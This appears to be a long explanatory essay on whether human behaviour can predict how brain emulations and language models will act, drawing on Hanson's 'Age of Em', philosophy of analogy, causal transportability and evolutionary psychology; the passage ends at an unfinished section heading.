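# Predicting the behaviour of digital minds from human behaviour

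## Digital minds and the argument from human behaviour

A digital mind is a mind, or a system that behaves like one, that runs on computer hardware. The term does not imply consciousness. People who want to forecast how digital minds will behave often ask what humans have done in similar circumstances. They might ask whether a digital copy of a human worker would accept an eighty-hour week and obey every order. One person might say no, because most people refuse such terms when they have a choice, while another might say yes, because a few people accept them and a firm could copy one of those few. Both are using facts about humans to predict the behaviour of something that is not human, and they disagree because they rely on different facts.

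People apply this reasoning, the human analogy, to both emulations and language models. An emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em" for short, is a digital mind that engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain and running a working model of it. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of human writing. Emulations of humans do not yet exist, but researchers can already test language models.

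### Emulations and language models

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the making of an emulation into three kinds of work: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and building a running model from the two. Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers give each neuron an equation for how it adds up its inputs and fires, tune the equations against any recordings they have, and connect the model to a real or simulated body.

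As of late 2026, no one can simulate a whole human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes this as "likely a few decades away". The largest piece of human brain reconstructed down to its synapses, the contact points between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, and by 2025 proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Stanford has announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that scientists still have to spend five years collecting the data for it.

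The field has got much further with the fruit fly. In 2024, researchers published a map of a whole adult fly brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks, grooms its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that its brain model is based on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The new part was the link to a body. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years and, eventually, a human.

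Only part of the simulated fly came from a measured brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates the measurements from the assumptions. The map supplied the wiring and the number of contacts between cells, but not the strength of the signal at each contact, the way contacts change with learning, or the effect of a signalling chemical such as octopamine. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. The model still got some results right, such as activity spreading from the neurons that sense sugar to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of its other predictions and contradicted the rest. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concludes that "we have not uploaded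 flies" after finding that most of a later wave of hobbyist demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

Most current brain models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond and help to regulate alertness, mood and motivation in humans. An emulation with the same wiring as the original person could therefore still tire at a different hour or care less about the job. The analogy with humans depends on the emulation being faithful, and nobody yet knows which biological details it must reproduce.

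Developers build a language model by training an artificial neural network, not by scanning a brain. They show the network an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human authors, and adjust its internal connections until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then train it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks, so that it responds to users in a fairly steady character, the Assistant persona. According to one hypothesis, the persona selection model, this later training mostly picks out a character that the network had already learned from human writing. In late 2026, language models are in everyday use, including for long stretches of office and programming work, so anyone can test how one responds to an unreasonable order by giving it one.

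Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches the original system's outputs but may not reproduce their internal causes, while an emulation matches the outputs because it runs the same causal process, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but the diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

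Commercial language models learn from the writing of a great many people, which provides far more information than one diary would, but none of them is a copy of a particular person. A forecaster may expect a faithful emulation of a person to respond to a new situation as that person would have, and for the same reasons. A language model resembles humans in its output, but experiments are needed to find out how far that resemblance extends beyond the situations people have written about.

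### The plain form of the analogy

The most detailed use of the human analogy comes from Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed it in June 2016 for the economics site Econlib and reduced many of its arguments to a single pattern:

1. Humans typically do X in situation Y.
2. Ems are copies of humans.
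3. So ems will typically do X in situation Y.

In this inference, humans are the source, meaning the population that the finding comes from, and digital minds are the target. One of Hanson's milder forecasts, for example, is that ems would crowd into cities. Humans do so because they gain from being near one another, and ems would gain from it too, since signals take time to travel.

Caplan meant the summary as a criticism, and the weak point is the word "typically". The first premise is about a population, so it can be true that humans typically refuse an eighty-hour week even if a sizeable minority would take it. The second premise is about individual ems, each of which has a human original. The conclusion follows only if those originals are typical in the relevant respect, or if nearly every human does X. For language models, the second premise also has to change to something like "language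 models learned from human writing", and the conclusion would then not follow even if the writers were perfectly typical.

Hanson had been working on the scenario for more than twenty years. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994) he asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to build human-level artificial intelligence by other means. To answer that question, the book assumes that emulations are cheap, repeatedly applies the standard findings of physics, economics and the human sciences to work out what else would be true, and combines the results into one consistent picture. Where a detail is uncertain, Hanson picks the most likely value, or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. For instance, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He does not claim that the scenario will happen. He told Scientific American, in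 *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he wanted to show how much detail theory can supply about one specific future, and that he thought other futures deserved books too.

Hanson's forecast about working hours shows the method in use. Because a firm can copy an em whenever it has spare hardware, the supply of workers is practically unlimited. Hanson expects that once developers have scanned about 1,000 humans and found about 1,000 useful tweaks (small direct edits to an emulated mind), competition will push nearly all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Workers who earn that little must work most of the time to pay for their own hardware. He suggests perhaps 12 hours per subjective day (a day as the em experiences it), or 84 hours over seven such days. He uses economics to predict this pressure, then relies on human behaviour in assuming that minds like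 ours would respond by working rather than by refusing or breaking down.

Hanson assumed in the book that other forms of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which would leave a long period of high demand for em labour. That now looks unlikely, because language models already do a good deal of skilled work while human emulation remains decades off. This weakens his forecast of how much work ems would find more than it weakens his claims about how they would behave, because those claims depend on an em's likeness to a human and not on which technology came first.

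Hanson argues that social science should apply to ems mainly because an em, as he defines it, has the same mental habits and style as the person whose brain it mimics. He adds that complex brains are poorly understood, so engineers could make only a limited set of tweaks and could not usefully redesign the mind. The situation would then change more than the mind, and people's situations have changed before. Hanson compares the gap between our lives and those of ems to the gap between our lives and those of farmers and foragers. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply to Caplan posted on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that we already use analogies with living people to understand people of the past, whose working lives were very different from ours, and he sees no reason why this should stop being useful with ems.

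Caplan objects that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind while quietly assuming that ems are as human as anybody else. Hanson answers that he uses words like "people" for readability. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because Hanson's forecasts require only that ems act like humans, which could be true even if ems had no inner experience.

The podcaster Nikola Danaylov objected on different grounds, saying that no social science could justify features of Hanson's em society such as deleting emulations that cannot pay for their storage. Hanson, in *Is Social Science Extremist?*, took him to mean that nobody can predict free choices that involve ethics, and replied that such a rule would forbid nearly every forecast about society. But Danaylov's own words concern justification more than prediction. Predicting that firms will do something does not justify it, so on that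 reading the objection does not count against the human analogy. It is still a reason for caution about the assumptions of light regulation and strong competition, which are legal and political choices that no fact about human psychology can settle.

### Three meanings of human nature

Arguments of this kind often appeal to "human nature", which can mean at least three things. The first is the traits that every human has, such as the need for sleep. The second is the spread of traits across people, such as how many are unusually ambitious or unusually meek. The third is a reaction norm, which is the pattern of behaviours that one kind of mind shows across different environments. The zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the term in 1909, after finding that water fleas from a single genetic line grew differently shaped heads depending on how much food they had.

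Suppose a firm asks 100 accountants to work eighty hours a week, and 95 refuse and 5 accept. All 100 need sleep and make more mistakes without it, which supports the prediction that a faithful copy of any of them will too if it loses sleep to meet its hours. The 95 to 5 split supports a prediction about how many copies will accept. If the firm copies accountants at random, about one copy in twenty will accept, but if it copies only one of the five who accepted, under the same conditions, all the copies will. Now suppose one of the 95 refused only because she had another offer. This fact about her reaction norm (how her behaviour varies with her circumstances) supports the prediction that a million copies of her will refuse while other jobs are open to them and accept once there are none.

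Reaction norms are the most useful of these facts for a forecaster and the hardest to observe. The firm sees the accountant in one job market, on one day. To learn what she would do in another, it has to move her there or find people like her who have already been there. The history of work therefore matters for forecasts about ems, since it records how humans behaved under conditions that few readers have experienced.

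At least one apparent contradiction in the debate over Hanson's book comes from confusing the three meanings. Caplan writes that he sees "a largely constant human nature", since Shakespeare's characters seem as credible to him as modern ones. In the same review he says that ems might be nothing like ordinary people, because their makers could copy the most "robot-like" humans. Hanson remarked that these two objections seem to contradict each other about human constancy. They are compatible, though, if the first is about what people in every century share and the second is about how much people in the same century differ. Hanson's own view, that habits have changed mainly because people adapted to new situations, is a claim about reaction norms, and is also consistent with a human nature that has stayed the same since Shakespeare.

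The human analogy can fail in four places:

- **A different mix of individuals.** Whoever chooses which brains to scan and which copies to keep can fill a workforce with people who are rare among humans, and Caplan and Hanson disagree mainly about how docile the chosen few would be.
- **Edited minds.** A tweak changes how a mind responds, so that even complete knowledge of the human original would not settle what the edited copy does.
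- **Unprecedented situations.** No human has ever worked in a team of his own copies, or begun a working day knowing that he would be deleted at the end of it while another copy of him carried on.
- **A different origin.** A language model was never a particular human, and its likeness to humans, which comes from their writing, may not extend to the motives and limits that made the writers act as they did.

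## When a finding about one population holds for another

Each of these failures can make something true of humans false of digital minds. Toxicologists run a similar risk when they test a chemical on rats to protect people, and so do governments when they copy a policy from one city to another. Philosophers and statisticians have studied such cases closely, and much of what they learned applies to ems and language models.

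### What makes an analogy good

In an argument by analogy, known similarities between a source and a target are the grounds for concluding that a further fact about the source also holds for the target. The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed such arguments in the 1960s with terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of facts about the source that may or may not hold for the target. For a faithful emulation of an accountant, the positive analogy would include her memories and the wiring of her brain. The negative analogy would include the fact that a firm can run a thousand copies of the emulation at once. The accountant's acceptance of a twelve-hour day belongs to the neutral analogy as long as nobody knows whether the emulation would accept one too.

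Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because some similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent lines do, because those logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

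Counting similarities can mislead even when they are relevant, because a difference can make a finding more likely to hold. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles Mars today more than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Similarly, tiredness makes people refuse long hours, so an em that never tired would be more likely than a human to accept them, even though this makes it less similar to us.

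Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, those properties must be causally related in the source to the property being predicted, and no known difference between source and target may affect anything essential to that causal relation. For example, physicists once learned a good deal about heat by treating it as a fluid, but they later discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to how fluids flow, so the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard.

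Her causal requirement would also have ruled out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its crooked path and the crack it makes. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, so he inferred, correctly, that it would attract lightning too. He knew that the electrical fluid had all of these properties, but he knew of no cause that connected the twelve to its attraction to pointed metal.

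Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed two looser conditions in 2010. The first, which he calls prior association, requires whoever makes the argument to state a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the predicted one. This connection can be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation, but in forecasts of behaviour it will usually be causal. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference counts against the analogy only if it breaks the connection, so the same difference can undermine one forecast without affecting another.

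Hanson's forecast that ems would crowd into cities meets these conditions fairly well. The disadvantages of distance give both humans and ems a reason to crowd together, whether or not they need food. A forecast that ems would refuse a twelve-hour day is harder to defend, because people refuse for different reasons. An accountant might refuse because she has to collect her children from school, which would not apply to an em without children. But if she refuses because she finds the twelfth hour of accounts unbearable, an em might refuse too. A survey showing that most accountants refuse would not show which reason they have.

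Bartha's conditions still leave a lot to judgment. John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks this is unavoidable. In his view, no universal rule justifies analogies, and each one depends on particular facts about its subject. For ems, these would be facts about what causes people's behaviour and how fully an emulation reproduces those causes. Facts about emulations are hard to get, since nobody has an emulation of a human to examine.

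### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good stand-in for humans, a toxicologist seems to need to know how the chemical acts in humans, but a toxicologist who already knew that would not need to study the rats. One way to avoid the problem is to assume that findings carry over unless there is a known reason why they should not. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of no differences. A forecaster who assumed that ems were like humans until somebody proved otherwise would be making this mistake.

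Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source. They then check the target only at the steps where it is most likely to differ from the source in a way that matters. They prefer late steps that every route to the effect must pass through, because a difference anywhere earlier should show up there. Steel hopes this escapes the circle, because researchers never need to observe the whole process in the target.

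His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though fastest in mice. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In live rats, the remaining poison bound to liver DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, and human cells in the laboratory developed the same mutation. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, although mice and rats are much more closely related to each other than either is to us.

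The method can show the direction of an effect in the target population but not its size. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's theorem lets us infer that a cause which promotes an effect in the source population also promotes it in the target, as long as some members of the target have the mechanism intact. Applied to ems, the method might show that low wages would push some of them to work longer, but not whether that meant one in ten or nearly all.

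A more serious problem for forecasters is that the aflatoxin researchers were explaining something that had already happened. People had eaten the poison and some had fallen ill, so the researchers could look for traces. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, calls this attributive extrapolation and contrasts it with predictive extrapolation, where neither the cause nor its effect has yet occurred in the target. The late steps that Steel wants to compare don't occur until somebody applies the cause, and by then the forecast is no longer needed. Khosrowi concludes that Steel's method does little for people predicting the effects of a new policy from statistical data alone, and suggests that they also consider qualitative evidence.

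Every forecast about emulations of humans is predictive in this sense. Some early steps could still be checked before the late ones. For example, developers who had just built an em could test whether its attention faded after four hours of work, as the original person's did, before anyone had kept it on twelve-hour days for a year. Researchers can test language models directly, which makes the human analogy easy to check but also less necessary. Trott came to Steel's book through research that often draws inferences in the other direction, from language models to the human mind, and complains that researchers seldom discuss which conclusions this allows.

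Steel also warns that some interventions change the mechanism on which a forecast relies. He cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everybody gained. But landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, so they began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring villagers. Wages fell, and the landowners no longer had much reason to give the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies that had secured them labour at harvest time. Even someone who perfectly understood how the village worked before the project could still have failed to predict these changes. If digital workers can be copied cheaply, a labour market might change at least as much, since many of the habits of employers and employees depend on workers being scarce.

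### The transport formula

Causal findings can also carry over as numbers, if the right conditions hold. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on the subject lists threats to generalization and seldom states the assumptions that would permit it. Their first example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York has an older population, so the average effect there may differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the size of that group in New York:

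P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

The symbols are easier to follow with a case in mind, such as offering workers a twelve-hour day.

- **x** is the condition that somebody imposes, here the offer of a twelve-hour day.
- **y** is the outcome of interest, here that the worker accepts.
- **do(x)** means that somebody sets the condition from outside. Workers who seek out twelve-hour days are probably unusual, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the rest would do if a firm offered one to everybody.
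- **z** is a characteristic that divides the population into types, such as age group or temperament.
- **P** is a probability in the source and **P∗** is a probability in the target. The vertical bar means "given".
- **P(y | do(x), z)** is therefore the probability that a source member of type z accepts when offered a twelve-hour day, and **P∗(z)** is the share of the target that belongs to type z.
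- **Σ_z** is an instruction to work out the product for each type and add the results.

Suppose there are only two types of worker. Docile workers accept a twelve-hour day 90% of the time, and proud workers accept it 20% of the time. In a human population that is 30% docile, the overall rate is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 20% = 41%. Now suppose firms have mostly copied docile people, so that the emulated population is 95% docile, and each type responds just as it did among humans. The rate is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%. A forecaster who applied the human average to the emulated population would have predicted less than half the true rate.

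The formula is valid if z captures every difference between the two populations that affects the response. To make this precise, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect and an extra node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. The formula holds if z is a characteristic that people had before the treatment and if, once x is set and z is known, y does not depend on S. Formally, y must be independent of S given z and x in the diagram that remains after deleting all arrows into x. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a z "S-admissible".

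In the example, an arrow from S to temperament is harmless because it represents firms choosing whom to copy, which the formula corrects for. An arrow from S to the offer is also harmless. If ems simply receive such offers more often than humans do, this does not change how they respond to one. An arrow from S straight to acceptance prevents the finding from carrying over, because an em and a human of the same temperament may respond differently. Leaving that arrow out is an assumption that the analyst needs knowledge from elsewhere to defend. At the other extreme, an analyst who draws an arrow from S to every variable assumes that the two populations share no mechanism, and then the experiment on the source is no help.

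The choice of z matters just as much. Pearl and Bareinboim consider what happens if researchers record language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency is correlated with age but doesn't affect the response, so New Yorkers with a given level of proficiency may be much older than Angelenos with the same level, and may respond differently. An employer could easily make the same mistake with temperament. Suppose a firm classifies anyone who has never refused overtime as docile. Some of these people are docile, but others accept overtime because they are in debt. If their emulations have no debts, the emulations as a group won't accept overtime at the same rate as the humans did.

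The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. For example, morale (z) might predict whether workers keep to a twelve-hour day, but twelve-hour days also affect morale. The weights would then have to describe morale in the target population after the change, P∗(z | do(x)), rather than before it. Researchers can sometimes work out this distribution from other data. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) covers arbitrary diagrams, including some in which the differences between two populations rule out any transfer.

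Now suppose the ems respond differently from humans of the same type. Perhaps somebody has edited them, or perhaps a docile worker who gladly obeys a boss she knows is less willing when the order goes to ten thousand copies of her at once. If docile ems accept 40% of the time and proud ems 10%, the true rate is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.385, or 38.5%. The formula still gives 86.5%, because its acceptance rates come from humans.

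| Population | Docile share | Docile workers who accept | Proud workers who accept | True overall rate | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% | n/a |
| Ems, same responses | 95% | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Ems, changed responses | 95% | 40% | 10% | 38.5% | 86.5% |

The crude forecast of 41% is now nearly right, but only because the changes in the mix and in the responses happen to cancel out. To correct the formula, the forecaster would need to know how often each type of em accepts. Anyone who had measured that could calculate the answer without any human data, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

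When one type's response is unknown, the uncertainty in the overall rate depends on how common that type is. If only the proud ems have changed, in an unknown way, the overall rate must still lie between 85.5% and 90.5%, because so few ems are proud. If only the docile ems have changed, it could be anywhere from 1% to 96%. So if a firm copies almost exclusively one type of person, the forecast depends mostly on how that type responds to life as an em.

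Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. They can contain different proportions of each type, a factor can have a stronger effect in one than in the other, or a causal link can be present in one and missing from the other. Reweighting corrects only for different proportions. In one of his examples, extra tutoring improves the effect of schooling in one population but worsens it in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need help. A forecaster who adjusted only for the amount of tutoring would shift the prediction in the wrong direction. For ems, choosing whom to copy changes the proportions, while tweaks and unfamiliar situations can cause differences at the other two levels.

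### The dispute over reference classes

Forecasters can also set mechanisms aside and predict that a case will turn out much as similar cases did. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which works from the details of the case itself. There is good evidence for the outside view in everyday planning. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

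Hanson's post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) applies the outside view to the whole of history. It lists perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing and size, Hanson inferred that another was perhaps overdue and that the economy would then double every week to month. He also inferred that the first group to make the change would gain only a moderate advantage, because such advantages seemed to have shrunk with each transition. He expected critics to call the next transition an exception, and advised readers to be wary of such claims because people had also thought that the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies.

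Two days later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who debated Hanson at length that year, set out the opposing view in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). He argues that two things that share one property need not share any other. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition and arranged the transistors to carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like an abacus. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for Christmas shopping because each year's shopping has the same causes as the last. He expects it to fail when cases differ by more than "different draws from the same causal-structural generator", especially when the forecaster has a motive for choosing one set of cases over another.

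The post's main example is weaker now than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky mocked people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it was massively parallel and interconnected like the brain, saying they might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person. Neural networks now do a good deal of skilled work. They needed enormous amounts of training, so the resemblance was not enough on its own, but someone who took it as a hint in 2008 would have done better than someone who dismissed it. A resemblance can be a sign of shared causes that nobody has identified yet, as it was with Franklin's lightning.

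Hanson replied in the comments that his post had offered causes as well as a pattern. It suggests, for instance, that innovators displace their rivals less often as people get better at sharing information. That November, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he rejected the contrast between surface and depth. He argued that a hammer's colour and texture are superficial to somebody working out the cost of carrying it, but matter to somebody who wants to hang it on a wall. For Hanson, the question is which abstraction, or description that keeps some details and ignores the rest, suits the purpose. He thought that research on economic growth supplied suitable abstractions for the arrival of machine minds.

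Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that somebody still has to choose the abstraction, and that Hanson's hammer examples rely on causal reasoning to choose it. We know that an object's weight and shape matter for carrying it because we can picture ourselves fitting it into a toolkit. He argued that using one word for farming, industry and self-improving machines comes close to assuming that they will behave alike. Hanson responded that his abstractions did not group events arbitrarily, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on other growing systems.

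Yudkowsky had by then explained more clearly what he meant by "surface". His post *The Weak Inside View* (2008) describes the error as projecting a pattern forward when the causes that produced it are changing. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, came partly from the work of engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over that work, he would expect progress to speed up, but he would not say by how much. This kind of inside view is weak in that, like Steel's theorem, it gives a direction but no quantity.

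Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes how people use the outside view in argument. In what it calls "reference class tennis", each side picks the set of past cases that suits it. Hanson compared the arrival of self-improving machines to the invention of farming. Another writer compared belief in their arrival to prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a comparison, he would choose the origin of life. When someone forecasts how long homework will take, the past cases differ from one another about as much as they differ from the new one, so the new case is in effect another draw from the same set. None of the three comparisons comes close to meeting that standard.

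Hanson thought it unfair to suggest that he wanted to end the discussion, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He cared more about how well grounded the abstractions were, and he thought inside views tended to use less familiar abstractions and longer chains of inference, which leave more room for error.

The transport formula helps show where Yudkowsky and Hanson are each right. Applying a past average unchanged assumes that nothing affecting the outcome differs between the old cases and the new one. Yudkowsky's barrel guarantees this, but the formula requires less. Two populations may differ in many ways as long as members of the same type respond alike, and choosing the types is close to what Hanson means by choosing an abstraction. But Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about how to choose them, because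 only causal knowledge can show that the types are right, as in the example of age and language proficiency. A forecaster estimating how long ems will work could look at salaried employees, soldiers or bonded labourers and get a different answer from each. The choice among them should depend on why each group worked the hours it did, and on which of those reasons would apply to an em.

Yudkowsky's objection applies more strongly to some uses of the human analogy than to others. He made an exception for networks that are as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other. A faithful emulation would qualify, so there is good reason to expect evidence about how individuals respond to fatigue or praise to apply to it. There is less reason to expect this of averages for whole populations. The length of the working week, for example, has depended on wages, laws and who was looking for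 a job, and an economy in which minds can be copied cheaply could change all of these. Present language models are not similar enough to human brains to qualify, so the exception does not support applying even the findings about individuals to them.

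## What humans share and why it lets them predict each other

In making that exception, Yudkowsky assumed that human brains are much alike. People routinely predict strangers successfully, which suggests he was right. Drivers expect others to stop at red lights, and shopkeepers expect customers to prefer the lower of two prices. To judge whether such predictions would work for a digital mind, a forecaster needs to know why they work for humans.

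### Hume on the uniformity of mankind

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume claimed that human nature has stayed the same in all nations and ages. He thought that anyone who wanted to understand the Greeks and Romans could study the French and English and apply the results with few mistakes. He also thought that a traveller who described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge was as certain to be lying as one who described centaurs.

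Hume mainly claimed that people share motives. He named ambition, vanity, friendship and a few others, and thought every society contains some mixture of them. He did not expect everyone in the same circumstances to behave identically, because characters and opinions differ, and custom and education shape the mind from infancy. He also thought irregular behaviour often has a cause that observers have missed. For example, a person who is usually obliging may answer irritably because they have toothache.

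Hume's examples of reliable prediction rest on different grounds. He said that a man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon should not expect to find it there an hour later. That could be true even if nearly all Londoners were honest. If one passer-by in fifty would take the purse and 200 people walk past, the chance that nobody takes it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. Hume was also sure that an honest and wealthy friend would not stab him for his silver inkstand, because he knew the friend's character. Only his prediction that the friend would not hold a hand in the fire until it burned away relied on something true of practically everyone. Someone who knew only that an em was a copy of some human could expect it to avoid pain, but would not have the same grounds for trusting it with valuables.

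### Why complex adaptations are nearly universal

Hume described this uniformity without explaining where it came from. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides explained it through the genetics of sexual reproduction, and Yudkowsky retold their argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). The argument concerns complex adaptations, the intricate features that natural selection built up because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The eye is one example, and Tooby and Cosmides think the mental machinery behind sexual jealousy is another.

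1. A complex adaptation has many parts that depend on one another, so its development requires many genes.
2. In a sexual species, each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which breaks up sets of genes that worked well together.
3. If the necessary genes were uncommon, hardly anyone would inherit them all. In Yudkowsky's example, an adaptation needs six genes and a tenth of the population carries each one. The chance of having all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million.
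4. A gene that is useful only alongside others therefore brings almost no advantage while the others are rare, and selection cannot spread it. Complex adaptations have to evolve gene by gene, with each new part spreading after the parts it relies on have become nearly universal.
5. By the time an adaptation has dozens of parts, almost every member of the species has all of them.

The more genes an adaptation needs, the more common each one must be for most people to have the full set. If an adaptation needed 100 genes and 99% of people carried each one, only about 37% would have them all. For 90% to have them all, each gene would need a frequency of about 99.9%.

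Human bodies fit the argument well. Practically everyone has two lungs, a stomach and a pancreas, connected in the same way, although stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides expect minds to vary in the same limited way. They imagine that everyone has a mechanism for aggression, but that people inherit differences in how much provocation triggers it. One gene, or many genes with small separate effects, can change a threshold like this without disrupting the rest of the mechanism.

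Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the genetic variation between people to disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins of their hosts, so people benefit from having proteins that differ from their neighbours'. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two. As a side effect, the varied proteins slightly alter people's tastes, talents and temperaments.

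The argument has exceptions. Men and women can differ in complex ways because both carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a switch on the Y chromosome activates one set or the other. The environment can also act as a switch, as when diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. And if a trait is most useful when it is rare, selection can preserve several variants indefinitely.

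One reader of Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that a gene can spread even if only 20% of the population carries the gene it depends on, as long as it doesn't harm everyone else. Its advantage would be a fifth as large, which may still be enough. Kaj Sotala's reply, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), drew on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending to stress that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

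Some humans are unlikely to have wholly different mental machinery from others, but differences of degree matter a great deal for forecasts about work. Two accountants may both be capable of boredom, pride and fear of dismissal, yet respond differently to the offer of a twelve-hour day because one feels these things more strongly. Knowing what people share helps a forecaster identify what will influence them, but not predict at what point each person will give in.

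### Predicting people by simulating them

Because human minds work in much the same way, each of us can use our own mind as a model of other people's. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed in 1986 that we predict each other this way. According to their simulation account, someone predicts a colleague's choice by imagining that he has the colleague's beliefs and desires and letting his own mind decide what to do. He then expects the colleague to do that, instead of acting on the decision himself. He doesn't need to understand how his mind reached the decision, just as an engineer can test a model wing in a wind tunnel without being able to solve the equations of airflow.

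A few years earlier, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about two men who reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked which man would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second. The philosopher Alvin Goldman doubted that so many people knew a general rule about near misses, and thought it more likely that they had imagined themselves at the airport. The rival view, which philosophers call the theory theory, is that people apply such rules, mostly without being aware of them. Many researchers now think that people do both.

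Simulation can fail because the predictor imagines the wrong circumstances, or because his own state affects the answer. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein found that people who had just exercised at a gym were more likely than people about to exercise to think that thirst would bother lost hikers. Simulation can also fail because the other mind works differently, and the predictor may get no warning of this. If he imagines how he would feel about being switched off, he will get an answer whether he is trying to predict an em or a pocket calculator. The answer may be accurate for a faithful em, which would have the same machinery as its human original.

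### What varies between cultures

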